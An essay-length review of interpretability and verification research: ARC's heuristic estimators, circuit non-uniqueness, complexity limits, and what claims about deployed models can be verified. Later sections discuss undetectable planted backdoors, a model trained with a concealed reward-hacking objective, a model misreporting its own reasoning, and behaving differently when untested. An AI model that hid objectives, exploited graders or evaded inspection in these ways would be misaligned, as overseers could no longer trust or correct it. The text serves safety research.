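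The two-neuron network, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), gives a small example. Suppose x comes from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1) and we want to know the variance of the output. Each neuron's activation has a variance of about 0.34, so if we assume the neurons are independent, the output's variance is 0.68. But the neurons are never active together, because one needs a positive x and the other a negative x. Taking this into account lowers the estimate to 0.36, which is correct. The first estimate was reasonable given what we had noticed, but it was nearly twice the true value. A sound method that used only the two variances would have avoided this error, but it could have concluded only that the answer lies between 0 and 1.36.

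Gabriel Wu, then visiting ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation of the transformer that finds the largest of several integers. It roughly follows the cubic proof by Gross and colleagues, but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. For four integers, the proof guaranteed an accuracy almost five percentage points below the true value, and ARC reports that Wu's estimates come much closer. Unlike a proved lower bound, however, an estimate can exceed the true accuracy.

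### Counting the bits in an explanation

Since a heuristic explanation proves nothing, ARC needed another way to judge whether it is any good. Surprise accounting asks how unlikely a phenomenon still seems once we have the explanation. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so correctly calling a fair coin toss is worth 1 bit. The measure has two parts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

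The first part counts the details the explanation had to get right and corresponds to the length of a proof. The second corresponds to how loose a proof's bound is.

ARC illustrates this with an eight-input circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. It has two halves, each a tree of seven AND or OR gates that receives all eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random but seems to output TRUE for every input. The table shows how the total falls as an analyst notices more of the circuit's structure.

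| What the analyst has noticed | Bits in the explanation | Bits remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely for each of the 256 possible inputs, so each input contributes 1 bit of surprise. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, which reduces the surprise to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.42 bits, per input.

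The next step is to check the NOT gates. Each connection in one half has a counterpart in the other. In the first layer, exactly one connection of each pair has a NOT gate, while in later layers either both have one or neither does. Checking the 15 pairs takes 15 bits. If the AND and OR gates are otherwise random, this pattern makes the two halves disagree slightly more often than chance, which raises the probability of TRUE to 0.78. This increase barely justifies the extra bits.

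The last pattern takes 7 bits, one for each pair of gates, and fully explains the circuit's output. For example, if one half computes "a AND b", the other computes "(NOT a) OR (NOT b)", which is true exactly when "a AND b" is false. One half is therefore always the negation of the other. Since one of them must be true, the final OR gate always outputs TRUE.

The best explanation of this circuit is also a proof, but that isn't true of every circuit. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, the best available explanation would probably treat its output as random. The example also shows that progress can be hard to measure, because the pattern of NOT gates seems almost worthless until someone finds the matching pattern of AND and OR gates.

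ARC decides when to stop looking by comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the phenomenon. ARC built this circuit by choosing one half at random and then negating it, so an analyst who knew that would have no reason to expect anything better than 23 bits. For a trained network, estimating the amount of optimisation usually requires judgement.

### AlgZoo

In January 2026, ARC applied this standard to some very small trained networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of transformers and recurrent networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. A recurrent network takes in one item at a time and updates a list of hidden activations, h, at each step. ARC spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They start with h = 0 and compute

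new h = ReLU(W_hh h + W_hi x)

for each number x. After the last number, the product W_oh h gives a score for each position.

The 10-parameter network has two hidden neurons and receives two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so its task is to pick the smaller one. ARC's analysis led to a version with hand-chosen weights of 1 and −1 that is always right. After the first number, its neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀). After the second, they hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). Subtracting the second of these values from the first gives the first position's score, x₁ − x₀. The second position's score is x₀ − x₁, so the position of the smaller number always gets the higher score.

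The trained network does something similar, but less exactly. The second position's score minus the first's always has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend on which neurons are active, which divides the inputs into six regions. In four of them, the relative sizes of a₀ and a₁ guarantee the right answer. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes. There a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048, so the network is wrong only in a thin wedge along the line. The wedge contains about 1 in 13,000 inputs (1 in 2π × 2,048), very close to the measured error rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be that precise.

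The explanation uses 14 bits for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for the comparisons in the first four regions, and about 22 for the near-equality in the other two. ARC thinks the total of 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that went into training, and considers the network fully understood.

The number of regions grows exponentially with a network's depth, so checking each one soon becomes impractical. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases for a 32-parameter network that takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC's estimates of the network's accuracy were roughly as efficient as sampling, and ARC describes the network, with some doubt, as more or less fully understood.

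The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons, receives ten numbers, and is right 95.3% of the time. Here ARC looked for features. Neurons 2 and 4 form a small circuit that is almost independent of the rest and keeps track of the largest number so far. On the inputs 3, 9, 5, an idealised version goes through these steps:

| Number received | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
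| 9 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Neuron 2 holds the maximum up to the previous number, and neuron 4 holds the latest increase. Neurons 1, 6 and 7 build on these two. Neurons 1 and 6 each hold the maximum with one recent number left out, minus the latest number. This helps with the task because when the largest number is left out, the maximum of the rest is the second largest. ARC used the idea to design a 22-neuron network that is right 99% of the time.

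That success didn't explain the trained network. Most of its other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC could not match them to neurons in the hand-designed version. Even for the five neurons it described, ARC had not worked out how much the approximation errors matter. The running maximum would be a respectable finding by the usual standards of interpretability, but ARC regards the explanation as incomplete because it doesn't explain why the network is right 95.3% of the time rather than 80% or 99%.

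### Matching random sampling

ARC ended *AlgZoo* with a challenge to estimate the accuracy of the 432-parameter network as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. Running the network on 1,000 random sequences takes about three million multiplications and typically gives its accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points. Because a single estimate could be right by luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights many times and averaging the squared error of the estimates over the altered networks.

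The challenge is an instance of a conjecture from ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), which ARC calls the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is that every architecture has a mechanistic estimator G that does at least as well as sampling. G receives the network's weights θ and an explanation π of their structure. The explanation may be about as long as the weights and does not have to be intelligible to people.

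ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, the estimator must deduce its answer from the network's structure and never assume that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, the explanation suggests an average output of 0, and 100 test inputs all give 1. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, because only 100 of the 2ⁿ inputs have been checked and it has no structural reason to extend the result to the others.

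As first stated, the principle had a loophole, because the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC closed it by splitting the network's input into two parts, c and x. The estimator has to give the average output over x for a randomly chosen c, and there are usually too many values of c for the explanation to list all the answers. With enough computing time for about 1/ε² runs of the network M, it must satisfy

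E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x M(c, x)]

where E stands for an average and Var for a variance. The right-hand side is the average squared error of a sampling method that uses 1/ε² runs.

The principle would be of little use if nobody could find the explanation, so a second version requires an algorithm that builds it while the network trains, using an amount of computation proportional to that of training. Neither version requires G to check that the explanation is true, which is a major difference from compact proofs. A wrong explanation could lead G to a confident and badly wrong estimate, whereas wrong labels in the proofs about group operations could only weaken the guarantee.

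### Progress on trained and random networks

Two readers soon worked out more of the 432-parameter network. One found that three quantities largely predict the activations of four neurons: the largest number so far, the second largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. The other used the pattern of active neurons to reduce the network's remaining steps to a single linear operation. Both relied on observed activations, and neither produced the estimate from the weights that the challenge requires. In May 2026, ARC still described methods for making such estimates for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models".

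ARC has concentrated on networks with random weights, which contain no learned structure. It hopes to solve this case first and then adapt the methods to each step of training. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes ARC's most successful method, cumulant propagation. The method calculates statistics of the activations one layer at a time, instead of running inputs through the network.

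For the absolute-value networks, one such step is enough. If x has a standard normal distribution, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each have an average of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. We can add these to get the two-neuron network's average output, about 0.80, without running it. In deeper networks, the distributions become more complicated. The simplest version of the method tracks little more than the average of each activation. More detailed versions add covariances, which describe how pairs of activations vary together, and then higher-order statistics called cumulants, which measure departures from a normal distribution. If the method tracks statistics up to order K, its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K as the network's width n increases.

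Wu and colleagues proved that, at any fixed depth and for small enough errors, the method needs about n times less computation than sampling. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions, but experiments with ReLU networks gave similar results. At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

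The method is especially good at estimating how likely rare events are. One test involved estimating how often an output of a four-layer network exceeds 3. For events with a probability of around 1 in 570,000, the typical error was below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. Sampling the network that many times would almost always miss such an event.

Depth remains a problem for analytic methods. In 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd launched a competition to find better estimation methods, in which entrants could also use sampling. The first phase used random networks with 32 layers and a width of 256. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. In *predicting a network without running*, the participant jamesrahenry compared analytic methods with sampling at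 various network sizes and found them almost equal at the size used in the first phase. Analytic methods stayed ahead up to about 24 layers at a width of 64, and up to more than 48 layers at a width of 1,024. For the second phase, which closed in October, the organisers chose wider and shallower networks to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive.

### Rare events without a guarantee

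Mechanistic estimates are appealing for safety because they could reveal a danger that has never occurred in testing. ARC gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing this catastrophe by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately. Multiplying them gives the probability of the catastrophe, 10⁻¹⁸.

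In the same example, if a single hidden trigger causes all three conditions, they always occur together and the true probability is one in a million. The estimate is then too low by a factor of a trillion. The method is unsound, in the sense used in verification, because it can produce an error this large that can't be detected from the calculation.

The theorem about random networks doesn't remove this problem. It guarantees a small error on average over random choices of weights, so the estimate could still be badly wrong for a particular network. Training also selects weights that are far from random. Wu and colleagues say that their method has good guarantees only for networks at initialisation, and they expect that extending it to trained networks will require information about how training changed the weights.

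Even an accurate estimate may not be enough. If a language model fails on 10⁻¹⁸ of the roughly 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs, an attacker still has about 10²⁹ failures to look for. An average output also doesn't establish a structural claim, since the estimate of 0.80 is correct for both absolute-value networks. One could in principle combine a circuit with its network, as solver users do, and estimate how often the two disagree. That would be a structural estimate, but it would not show that they always agree.

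The name "near-formal verification" therefore seems too strong. These estimates have an advantage over sampling because they account for the whole distribution of inputs instead of generalising from a few cases. But unlike a proof, they depend on the assumption that no important structure is missing.

ARC replies that a sufficiently thorough search for structure could make a conclusion robust, but it has formalised only parts of this idea. Surprise accounting provides a stopping rule, but applying it requires knowing how much optimisation went into the network. The matching sampling principle provides a numerical test, but at any given budget it is too weak for very rare events. With a budget of a million runs, an estimator that always answers zero passes the test for any event with a probability well below one in a million, because sampling would almost always give zero too. ARC expects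 that an estimator that matches sampling on every network would do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure. This expectation matters most for safety, but the principle does not include it.

The largest gap is in finding structure and describing it in a form an estimator can use. Michael Winer of ARC writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that ARC plans to record structure during training, because someone could disguise it in the finished weights. His best guess is that an explanation should consist of short programs that could have produced the network. He says ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. He thinks good toy examples would be a major step forward, and that continued failure to find them "will be a huge red flag".

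## Mathematical limits on identifying and verifying structure

Better tools could make structure easier to find, but some obstacles would remain with any tool. Several circuits or algorithms can satisfy the same criteria equally well, so meeting those criteria does not identify a unique one. There is probably no fast way to answer some questions about circuits for every network. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an adversary can hide a behaviour from every efficient search.

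### Counting every circuit in a small network

The exclusive-or network from Hadad and colleagues is small enough to check every subset of its six components, which are v1 = x2, v2 = v3 = x1, v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2 and v6 = 0. Of the 64 subsets, 16 return x2 on all four inputs, as the full network does. Five of the 16 contain no unnecessary components. These five, which have no component common to all of them, are v1 alone and the four pairs that combine v2 or v3 with v4 or v5.

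Many of the 64 subsets must compute the same function, because they can compute only four different functions (0, x1, x2 and x1 ⊕ x2).

In 2025, Méloux and colleagues ran exhaustive searches of this kind on small MLPs trained on Boolean functions. They tested two common strategies. One is to find a circuit and then work out what it computes, and the other is to start with an algorithm and look for places in the network that match it. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), they found several error-free circuits for the same behaviour, several interpretations of the same circuit, and several algorithms that causal abstraction could match to the same network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that many incompatible circuits still passed when circuits were required to be minimal.

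Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) report something similar for GPT-2 on the IOI task in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, so the problem may not be limited to small Boolean networks. Their search learns which of the model's roughly 32,500 connections to keep and sets the rest to zero. After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96. Each circuit ranks the right name above the wrong one 100% of the time. Removing either one from the model reduces accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names.

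As they collected 20 such circuits, the part common to all of them kept shrinking. They also found a circuit with only three connections. None of the three was indispensable, because they could exclude any one and still find good circuits.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model normally runs several mechanisms side by side. Their figures are also consistent with a more cautious reading, that a search over 2^32,500 subsets may assemble a working circuit the intact model doesn't rely on. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's connections and about 30,000 others in place, yet the model fails. Unless the 96 shared connections are crucial, the second circuit seems to work alone but not when the other connections are present, like v2 and v4 in the exclusive-or network.

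How often alternative circuits exist may depend on the input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

Structure also varies between networks that behave identically. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) reports on 30 recurrent networks trained to track whether the number of 1s so far in a sequence was odd or even. All reached 100% accuracy, but at the same threshold for successful interchange interventions, the circuit had two hidden units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

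### When several explanations can all be right

Multiple explanations are a problem only if they conflict. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) gives two harmless cases. An analyst can add a variable that has no effect on the output, or describe the same values in different coordinates, such as p + q and p − q instead of p and q. Each change produces a formally different circuit that is just as faithful.

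A network may also contain several real mechanisms for one behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a 2024 finding that several pathways in Llama-2 7B write the answer in parallel during step-by-step reasoning. In such a case, each pathway can be sufficient for the behaviour without being the only mechanism behind it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes this situation, called overdetermination, from underspecification, in which the data are too limited to decide between explanations. Allowing fewer candidate explanations remedies underspecification, while asking the network more varied questions remedies overdetermination.

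Suppose either of two attention heads is enough to produce an answer. Damaging one head at a time does not change the answer, so this experiment would miss both. Starting from a corrupted run and restoring one head at a time reveals both. If the answer requires both heads, damaging them one at a time reveals each head, but restoring only one does not recover the answer.

Asking fewer questions can only increase the number of explanations that fit equally well. Preferring simpler explanations sometimes helps to choose among them, but not always. In the exclusive-or network, v2 and v3 are exact copies, so a preference for simple circuits gives no reason to choose the pair v2 and v4 over the pair v3 and v4.

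Two algorithms may still conflict by predicting different results for the same exchange of internal values. Whether causal abstraction rejects at least one of them, as one would expect, depends on how freely the analyst can match the algorithms' variables to the network.

### Matching almost any algorithm to almost any network

Philosophers raised this problem before interpretability researchers did. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses the "triviality" arguments of Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) against theories that put few limits on how a computation's states may correspond to those of a physical system. Under such theories, almost any physical system could count as carrying out almost any computation.

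Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a version of this for neural networks. Take a network that solves a task and any algorithm for the same task. Their theorem states that invertible maps of the network's layers exist under which the two agree after every interchange intervention. It covers interventions whose replacement values come from runs on actual inputs, including runs that contain earlier interventions of the same kind. It has five assumptions:

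- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer.
- The network has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in a suitable order, and a spare neuron in every layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

A toy network shows why this works. It takes two bits, a and b, and should answer "yes" only if both are 1. It has two hidden neurons and answers "yes" if the first is positive. Algorithm A stores a, then answers "yes" if a and b are both 1. Algorithm B stores 1 if a and b differ and 0 otherwise, then answers "yes" if the stored value is 0 and b is 1. The table translates the same hidden activations into labels for each algorithm. Each label contains the stored variable and the input's number.

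| Input | a, b | Hidden activations | Label for A | Label for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | (−3, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | 0, 1 | (−2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) |
| 3 | 1, 0 | (−1, 0) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| 4 | 1, 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 4) | (0, 4) |

To test algorithm A, we run input 2 but replace its stored value with the 1 from input 4. The label becomes (1, 2). No ordinary input has this label, so we can choose which activations it stands for. Algorithm A now outputs "yes", so we choose (5, 0), which makes the network output "yes" too. We can assign activations to every other missing label in the same way, for either algorithm.

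Both algorithms then pass every test, although they disagree about some exchanges. If input 2 receives its stored value from input 1, algorithm A outputs "no" and algorithm B outputs "yes". Both match the network because each has its own translation table, and the tables perform the computation that the network was supposed to perform. In the full proof, Sutter and colleagues build such a map layer by layer and use the spare neurons to carry the rest of the information forward.

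The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but the experiments also tested networks that could not. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible non-linear maps to match language models from the Pythia family to an algorithm for the IOI task, which first determines whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With these maps, even models with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training.

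In another experiment, a small MLP had to decide whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. Linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which would normally suggest that the intermediate result is hard to use there. With non-linear maps, the difference between layers disappeared. The choice of map can therefore affect claims about where a network holds a variable as much as claims about which algorithm it runs.

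### Restricting the map

One reply is to forbid such maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* proposes that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a stated class of maps, such as linear ones. In earlier work on the pairs task, researchers couldn't match the algorithm to separate groups of neurons, but they could match it to the activations after rotating them, a modest linear change. The paper also reports that, as of 2025, nobody had found a variable that a pretrained language model both uses and represents non-linearly.

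The experiments by Sutter and colleagues partly support this restriction. As the largest Pythia model learned the IOI task, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance. But the maps were sometimes more accurate than the model, so even a linear map may learn part of the task by itself.

*Parasite Features* (2026) gives theoretical conditions under which linear maps can find a "parasite" feature, which links causally unrelated features to imitate the variable an analyst is looking for. In its experiments, a subclass of linear maps found such features. With a somewhat more flexible map, the subject's gender could control whether a verb was singular or plural. The real variable might still exist elsewhere in the model, perhaps in non-linear form. Restricting maps to linear ones therefore avoids the general triviality result, but a successful match can still be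 spurious.

Another safeguard is to test the map on cases it was not trained on. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing on the IOI task, their non-linear map failed to generalise. This is good evidence that it had memorised names, though a map that does generalise could still be wrong.

A specification for verification has to include the map, because "the network implements A" has no definite truth value until someone states which maps are allowed. A proof can settle whether the network implements A under a specific map for every input in a specific domain.

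### The cost of finding a circuit

Even a precise question can take too long to answer. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves every instance in time that grows polynomially with the instance's size. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check quickly. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast algorithm for any of them would give fast algorithms for them all. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

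Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, classified many questions about circuits in MLPs. They treat a circuit as a set of neurons, and in most of the problems they remove the neurons outside it. The table gives their main results. "NP-hard" means at least as hard as every problem in NP, and the "coNP" versions concern questions where one can quickly check a counterexample instead of a solution.

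| Question | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Do some u or fewer neurons reproduce the output by themselves? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does removing some u or fewer neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can patching k or fewer neurons produce another input's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do some k or fewer neurons include a member of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
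| Does the output survive the removal of any k or fewer neurons from a set H? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Which circuit reproduces the output and has at least one neuron it can't lose? | Tractable | Open |
| Which neurons are active on every input in one list and on none in another? | Tractable | – |

The first row shows why general claims are harder than claims about single inputs. If a circuit has to work on only one input, we can check it by running it once. The claim that some circuit works on every input combines both logical forms, "there exists" and "for all," and checking even one proposed circuit can be hard. Problems of this combined form belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ, which researchers believe is larger than NP.

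Adolfi and colleagues prove hardness by reduction. They translate instances of a known hard problem into questions about circuits, so a fast method for answering those questions would also solve the known problem quickly. Under a standard assumption, the problem in the first row remains hard even when the network's depth or the circuit's size is small, because no algorithm can confine the exponential growth in running time to those quantities. A fast algorithm also can't guarantee finding a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. Counting the sufficient circuits is hard too, so in general an analyst can't calculate how many alternatives a circuit has.

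The sixth row describes quasi-minimal circuits, which are easy to find. Removing neurons one at a time in a fixed order leads from the whole network, which reproduces its own output, to the empty circuit. If the empty circuit fails, at least one removal makes a working circuit stop working, and a binary search can find such a removal quickly.

Adolfi and colleagues think this explains some of the mixed results of automated circuit discovery. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, runs in polynomial time. It is therefore unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits.

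If H is small, one can answer the question in the fifth row by trying every subset. For a claim about all inputs, the number of input neurons also has to be small. *The price of knowing how a network computes* takes a similar approach to the IOI task, using interchange interventions to test all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential attention heads in GPT-2 small. The full set of 144 heads has about 2 × 10^43 subsets.

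### Why verifying a ReLU network is hard

A solver doesn't have to search for a circuit if someone supplies it, but verification is still hard. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given property is NP-complete.

A small construction shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose a logical formula consists of clauses with three conditions each, such as (a or b or not c). Deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies every clause is a classic NP-complete problem. We can build a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable and this output:

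y = |a − ½| + |b − ½| + |c − ½| + … − (the sum of one neuron per clause)

Each absolute value takes two ReLU neurons. The neuron for the clause (a or b or not c) is ReLU(c − a − b). If we write true as 1 and false as 0, this neuron outputs 1 when a and b are false and c is true, which is the only assignment that violates the clause, and 0 otherwise.

Each absolute value is at most ½, so with n variables, y can't exceed n/2. It reaches n/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause neuron is 0, which means the inputs satisfy the formula. The specification "y is always below n/2" is therefore true exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. A verifier that could check every such specification quickly could also be used to determine quickly whether any such formula can be satisfied.

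Structural claims are no easier to verify. If no assignment satisfies the formula, y never exceeds n/2 − 1. We can add a neuron that computes ReLU(y − n/2 + ½), which some input activates if and only if the formula has a solution. The claim that this neuron is never active is about as simple as a structural claim can be, but verifying it is as hard as deciding whether the formula has a solution.

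### Worst cases and trained networks

These theorems show that some networks are hard to analyse, but trained networks might not be among them, since nobody trains a network to encode a difficult logical formula. NP-complete problems are also often manageable in practice, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating some circuit questions into logical formulas to use existing solvers. Hadad and colleagues note that ReLU networks can in principle be verified exactly if the specification is also piecewise linear, so the obstacle is computing time.

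Solvers have proved some properties of networks with millions of parameters, so worst-case hardness doesn't prevent all useful verification. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing search methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or too large. This evidence is indirect, since a poor search method can fail on an easy problem. Adolfi and colleagues argue that if such structure exists, researchers should describe it and design algorithms that use it.

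The practical consequence for verification is fairly modest. Unless P equals NP, no verifier can be sound, fast and conclusive on every ReLU network. A sound and fast verifier will therefore return "unknown" for some networks, but that is acceptable to someone who needs an answer about only one network and gets it.

### Behaviours that no efficient search can detect

An adversary can deliberately create hard cases. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a network can plant a behaviour that no efficient procedure can detect. The theorem applies to any kind of network if the inspector can only run it on chosen inputs, and to certain simple networks with random hidden weights even if the inspector also has all the weights and the training data.

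"Undetectable" here means that no efficient procedure can distinguish clean networks from altered ones noticeably better than chance. Suppose an efficient and sound procedure certified a tenth of the clean networks as free of planted behaviour. Because a sound procedure never certifies an altered network, its certificates would distinguish the two kinds noticeably better than chance, which contradicts the theorem. Any efficient and sound procedure must therefore withhold its certificate from almost all the clean networks in such a family.

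The case with full access matters most for interpretability, because researchers expected that examining the weights would reveal what tests miss. This part of the theorem doesn't cover transformers trained in the ordinary way, and it concerns behaviours planted by an adversary, not those that arise by accident. But it still rules out any general argument that access to the weights is enough to show that a behaviour is absent, since that argument would also apply to the networks the theorem covers.

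An inspector could avoid this limit by getting more than the finished network. The developer might supply a proof with the weights, or let the inspector observe or control training. ARC's plan to record structure during training is partly a response to the same danger. An inspector could also rely on a restricted architecture that makes the property easy to prove.

### Which structural claims remain verifiable

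The limits affect the claims in different ways, so a verdict on structural verification as a whole would be misleading.

| Claim | Ruled out in general | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| The network implements algorithm A | A meaningful test with unrestricted maps | A proof for a stated map and domain |
| This circuit matches the network on every input | A fast method that settles every case, unless P equals NP | Proofs for particular networks |
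| This is the only circuit | Inferring uniqueness from one circuit's faithfulness and minimality | Checking every alternative among a few components |
| Nothing else can do this component's job | A fast method that settles every case, unless P equals NP | Checking every combination of a few components |
| The network contains no planted behaviour | An efficient and sound method that certifies most clean networks of every kind | Proofs for suitable networks, or with evidence from training |

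These limits don't affect pure "there exists" claims that come with an example. They also don't affect claims over a small finite domain if the specification fixes the map and the patching.

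## Large deployed models and the conditions people want verified

People outside the field want to know whether a deployed model has a concealed objective, behaves differently when it detects no sign of testing, or would help someone build a weapon. Few want to know whether a circuit matches its network to within a tolerance. Nobody can prove or refute the first three conditions until someone expresses them as statements about inputs, weights and activations.

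### What "no concealed objective" would have to mean

Anthropic trained a model to exploit biases in reward models, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. That model had a concealed objective in the everyday sense, but a specification needs a definition of "concealed objective" that includes it and excludes ordinary models.

One definition, from economics, says that an objective is a utility function, which gives a number to every outcome, and that an agent has that objective if it always picks the action whose outcome has the highest number. But every network satisfies this definition, even the two absolute-value networks, because each perfectly maximises the function that gives 1 to whatever answer it produces and 0 to all others. Allowing only simple functions would help, but someone has to decide how simple they must be, and several may still fit. For example, "give the user a good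 recipe" and "get a high score from the grader" lead to the same answer on most prompts.

A structural definition might say that a model has an objective if some variable in its activations represents an outcome and steers the model towards it. To make "represents" precise, the definition must specify which maps from activations to variables are allowed, as in causal abstraction. "Outcome" is harder to define because it refers to events in the world, while the network only handles numbers computed from tokens.

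"Concealed" is no easier to define. Concealment seems to require that the model represents the truth and withholds it on purpose, but those terms also need definitions. If a variable counted as concealed whenever it affected the output without the model mentioning it, nearly every variable would qualify. A model can also describe its own reasoning wrongly without concealing anything. When Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, the standard school method, although its attribution graph showed a different method. Finally, "no" means ruling out every such variable, under every allowed map and on every input.

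It is possible to state narrower claims precisely:

| Condition people want | What lacks a definition | A narrower claim |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no concealed objective | "Objective" and "concealed" | On every prompt in a fixed list, the activation along a given direction in a given layer stays below a threshold |
| The model acts the same when nobody is testing it | Which cues reveal a test | On every prompt in a fixed list, deleting certain phrases about testing leaves the chosen action unchanged |
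| The model won't help anyone build a weapon | "Help" | On every prompt of up to ten tokens, the most likely next token is never one from a fixed list |

Anyone with the weights can check the first two claims by running the model on the whole list. The third covers about 10^47 prompts, so it would need a proof. But a model could satisfy each of these claims and still violate the condition that the claim replaces. It might represent its objective along another direction, or give dangerous help in words that are not on the list.

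### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to avoid relying on the internal definitions. In its framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may limit the probability of harm rather than rule it out.

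This replaces "the model has no concealed objective" with a condition on what the system does. If a controller can never let the water in a tank rise above five metres, its objective doesn't matter to anyone downstream, and its weights may not need inspecting. Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple started at the British research agency ARIA, set out to build a "gatekeeper" that would check an AI's proposed actions before they took effect.

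The hard parts are then building the world model and defining harm. Well-understood equations describe a tank of water, but nobody has equations for how people will respond to an assistant's emails. Andrew Dickson made this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that proofs give strong guarantees about systems of symbols, whereas the most worrying threats are physical and too complex to model accurately. For example, predicting whether a new genetic sequence is dangerous would require an extremely detailed model of the human body.

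Supporters can reply that a world model may include its own uncertainty, and that a cautious model may be good enough for a power grid or a factory. That seems right for narrow applications. For a general-purpose chatbot, Dickson's objection is hard to answer, because a valid proof that relies on a wrong world model can still fail to prevent harm. Even where the framework works, it guarantees only behaviour and would not establish how the network reaches its decisions.

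### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic published the most ambitious recent structural claim about deployed models in July 2026. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) argue that Claude models have a small set of internal representations that they can report, hold in mind and reason with, while most of their processing happens elsewhere. The title refers to global workspace theory, which explains conscious access in the brain by a shared space whose contents many specialised processes can use. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, describe several close similarities to the human workspace in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* The Anthropic team revised its report partly in response to their questions. The claim is about function, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on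 whether the models have subjective experience.

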